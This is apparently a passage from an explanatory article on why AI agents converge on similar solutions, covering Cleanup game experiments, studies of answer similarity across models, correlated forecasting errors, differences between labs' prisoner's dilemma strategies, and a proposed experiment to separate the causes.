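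The runs that maximised the total return missed a solution that many people would prefer. With Gemini writing the programs, sharing the cleaning lowered the average total return from 3.20 to 3.16 per step, but raised the worst-off player's return over 1,000 steps from −211 to 290. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the total fell further, from 3.12 to 2.57. If independent runs all arrived at permanent cleaners, that would be good evidence that this method suits the goal of a high total, but poor evidence that it is the best way to play Cleanup for anyone who also cares about how the cleaning is divided.

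The solution an agent reaches also depends on what it can change. Gallego gave an automated prompt-writing procedure a comparable number of evaluations but allowed it to change only the instructions. With Gemini and the goal of a high total, the procedure reached 1.34 per step, below the 1.93 that the original setup achieved without changes. Several agents restricted in this way might all settle on similar poor solutions because none could build the tools that a better solution requires.

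These runs did not compete with one another, and in each game a single program directed every player. The experiment is therefore evidence that agents with the same goal can find the same method independently, but it does not test whether rivals push each other towards that method.

### Alike where no answer is best

When no answer to a question is better than the others, a difference in payoffs can't explain why agents answer alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected questions of this kind, such as requests for a metaphor about time or a motto for a web page, from real conversations with chatbots. They gave 100 of these questions to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each question from each model.

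Jiang and colleagues compared the answers using text embeddings, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and values near 0 mean the texts are unrelated. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Sometimes the wording matched exactly, as when two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on text written by other models as possible causes, but did not test them.

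Whether 0.71 is high depends on how similar two different answers to one question would normally be. Jiang and colleagues note that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but describe this as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a style and length, even if they express quite different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared only answers of this kind, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72.

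By that standard, the least similar pairs of models were about as alike as one would expect from different ideas on the same topic. The comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians and the questions were not all the same. Some excess similarity remains. When Jiang and colleagues sampled repeatedly from individual models, using a technique meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of responses scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas.

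The metaphors for time show the same thing more directly, because readers can see what each answer compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 50 metaphors each and had another model label the comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of these answers, and in 90.2% of the answers they received from Jiang and colleagues, which came from 43 models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer's group tried, so agreement is probably lower on a typical topic.

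Nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same questions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and they might choose that comparison as often as the models do. If so, the models would be no more uniform than people, but they would still have acquired the habit from a common source. Agreement between rival agents from different companies may therefore only repeat what was common in the text their models learned from.

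Prompting can weaken this habit. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoided the obvious choice, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. So the models could produce alternatives that they seldom offered unprompted. Rival bidders with the same tendency would all use the familiar method even if they could carry out a better one.

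Shared mistakes are more revealing than shared successes, since independent agents may all get something right by reasoning well. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) describes a companion study in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.77. If three forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are this correlated, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasts.

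Some of that correlation does not come from training, since an event that nobody could have foreseen will make even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. But the models' forecasts were too high or too low on much the same subjects as people's forecasts had been before ChatGPT existed. Spiro suggests that the models inherited these biases from human writing.

Spiro also lists 14 features of AI systems that researchers independently invented three to five times each. One is attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Attention had four separate origins even when Spiro counted only inventions from different fields with no authors in common. That suggests some designs are good answers to common problems, although researchers who never work together may still read the same papers. The list also includes only features invented at least three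 times, so it doesn't show how often groups solved the same problem in different ways.

### Differences between laboratories

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) found that language models from different companies are not interchangeable, at least in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so shared training has not made them all behave alike. The study used one model from each of four Chinese laboratories. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 Mini then turned all the strategies into code, so that differences in the four models' programming skill would not affect the comparison.

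For each model, Zúñiga Bolívar simulated populations of 12 agents, each drawing on the strategies for its attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and a simulation ended when all the agents had the same attitude. The table gives the percentage of 500 simulations that ended with only aggressive agents. These simulations used the strategies that the models wrote in response to the most direct prompt. In the noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

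| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12 aggressive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 45% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 17% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 19% | 77% |
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without noise, aggression did worse than chance for every model. That fits the view that payoffs determine the outcome, since mutual cooperation yields high payoffs in long games. But how badly aggression did varied by model, and four of the six pairwise differences in the first column were statistically significant. The four models also differed from one another more than the average Chinese model differed from the average Western one, although the Western figures come from work that converted strategies into code differently.

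The models were told which attitude to take, so the table doesn't show which of them would cooperate most without that instruction. Its results depend heavily on what each model wrote when told to be aggressive. Qwen3-Max wrote aggressive strategies that never cooperated, which earned about 1 point a move against cooperative ones. GLM-5.1's aggressive strategies cooperated about a third of the time and earned about 1.8. Cooperative strategies from either model earned 3 against each other.

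The 500 simulations for each model all used the same 75 strategies. They give a precise estimate of how those strategies would evolve, but not of how much the result would change if the model wrote a new set. To check whether the choice of GPT-5.4 Mini mattered, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 convert about a tenth of the strategies again. The percentages for aggression moved by at most four points, but whether cooperative or neutral agents won more often changed in five of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

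The ranking can also change with the environment. Qwen3-Max's populations were among the most resistant to aggression without noise and the least resistant with it. An observer who saw only one of these conditions could easily mistake a reaction to the environment for a fixed trait of the model.

No population contained strategies from more than one laboratory, so it is unknown whether the differences would persist under direct competition. They might grow. In *CodeClash*, competing models' solutions became less alike from round to round.

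### Separating the causes

An experimenter could separate the possible causes by changing them one at a time. The models' origins are harder to isolate than they seem. *The Ensemble Age*, a blog post about programming agents, points out that two companies' agents may differ because of the models themselves, the software around them, or the way people divide work between them. To study the models, the experimenter would have to give them all the same software and the same role. The experiment could then run as follows:

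1. Choose two methods, A and B, that an agent can exchange without cost, and measure what each earns. Set the rules so that B earns more in half of the markets and A earns more in the other half.
2. Put four rival agents in each market. In half of the markets they are copies of one model, and in the other half they come from four different laboratories.
3. Within each of these halves, let the agents see their rivals' methods and earnings in half of the markets and only their own in the rest.
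4. Start two agents in each market on A and two on B.
5. In some additional markets, give each agent its own sample of past results and a different set of tools.
6. At the end, record how many agents use each method, and compare agents in the same market with agents that never met.

Suppose that agents usually end up on B in ordinary markets where B earns more. Each possible cause predicts a different pattern when the experimenter changes one condition:

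| Main cause of the likeness | Different models | Rivals' results hidden | Separate data and tools | A earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from their own results | Still alike | Still alike | Still alike | Alike on A |
| Imitating successful rivals | Still alike | Less alike | Still alike | Alike on A |
| Shared training | Less alike | Still alike | Still alike | Alike on B |
| Shared data and tools | Still alike | Still alike | Less alike | Alike on B |

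Real agents would probably show a mixture. The last column matters most for the claim, because only agents that respond to payoffs will change their preference when the better method changes. Gallego's comparison of two goals worked similarly.

Starting some agents on the worse method makes it easier to see whether agents prefer the better one. Suppose that in every round 20% of the agents using the worse method, A, switch to the better method, B, and 5% of those using B switch to A. After five rounds, 85% of the agents that started on B are using it. If agents had no preference and switched in both directions at a rate of 5%, the figure would be 80%, which is hard to tell apart from 85%. Among agents that started on A, 61% would be using B in the first case and 20% in the second.

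The experimenter would have to treat each market as one observation, because agents in the same market influence one another. Suppose all four agents end up on the better method in 50% of markets when rivals' results are hidden and in 80% when they are visible. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 39 markets of each kind, or 78 in all. The experimenter could use the same 78 markets to test for an equally large effect of the models' origins. Testing whether visible results have a larger effect on different models than on copies would take about four times as many markets, even if the difference between those effects was just as large.

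Running more markets cannot make up for testing only a few models. Copies of one model may become alike because of a peculiarity of that model, so the experimenter should repeat the single-model markets with several other models. The mixed markets should also draw their models from more than one set of four laboratories, since models from some laboratories may have learned from one another's output.
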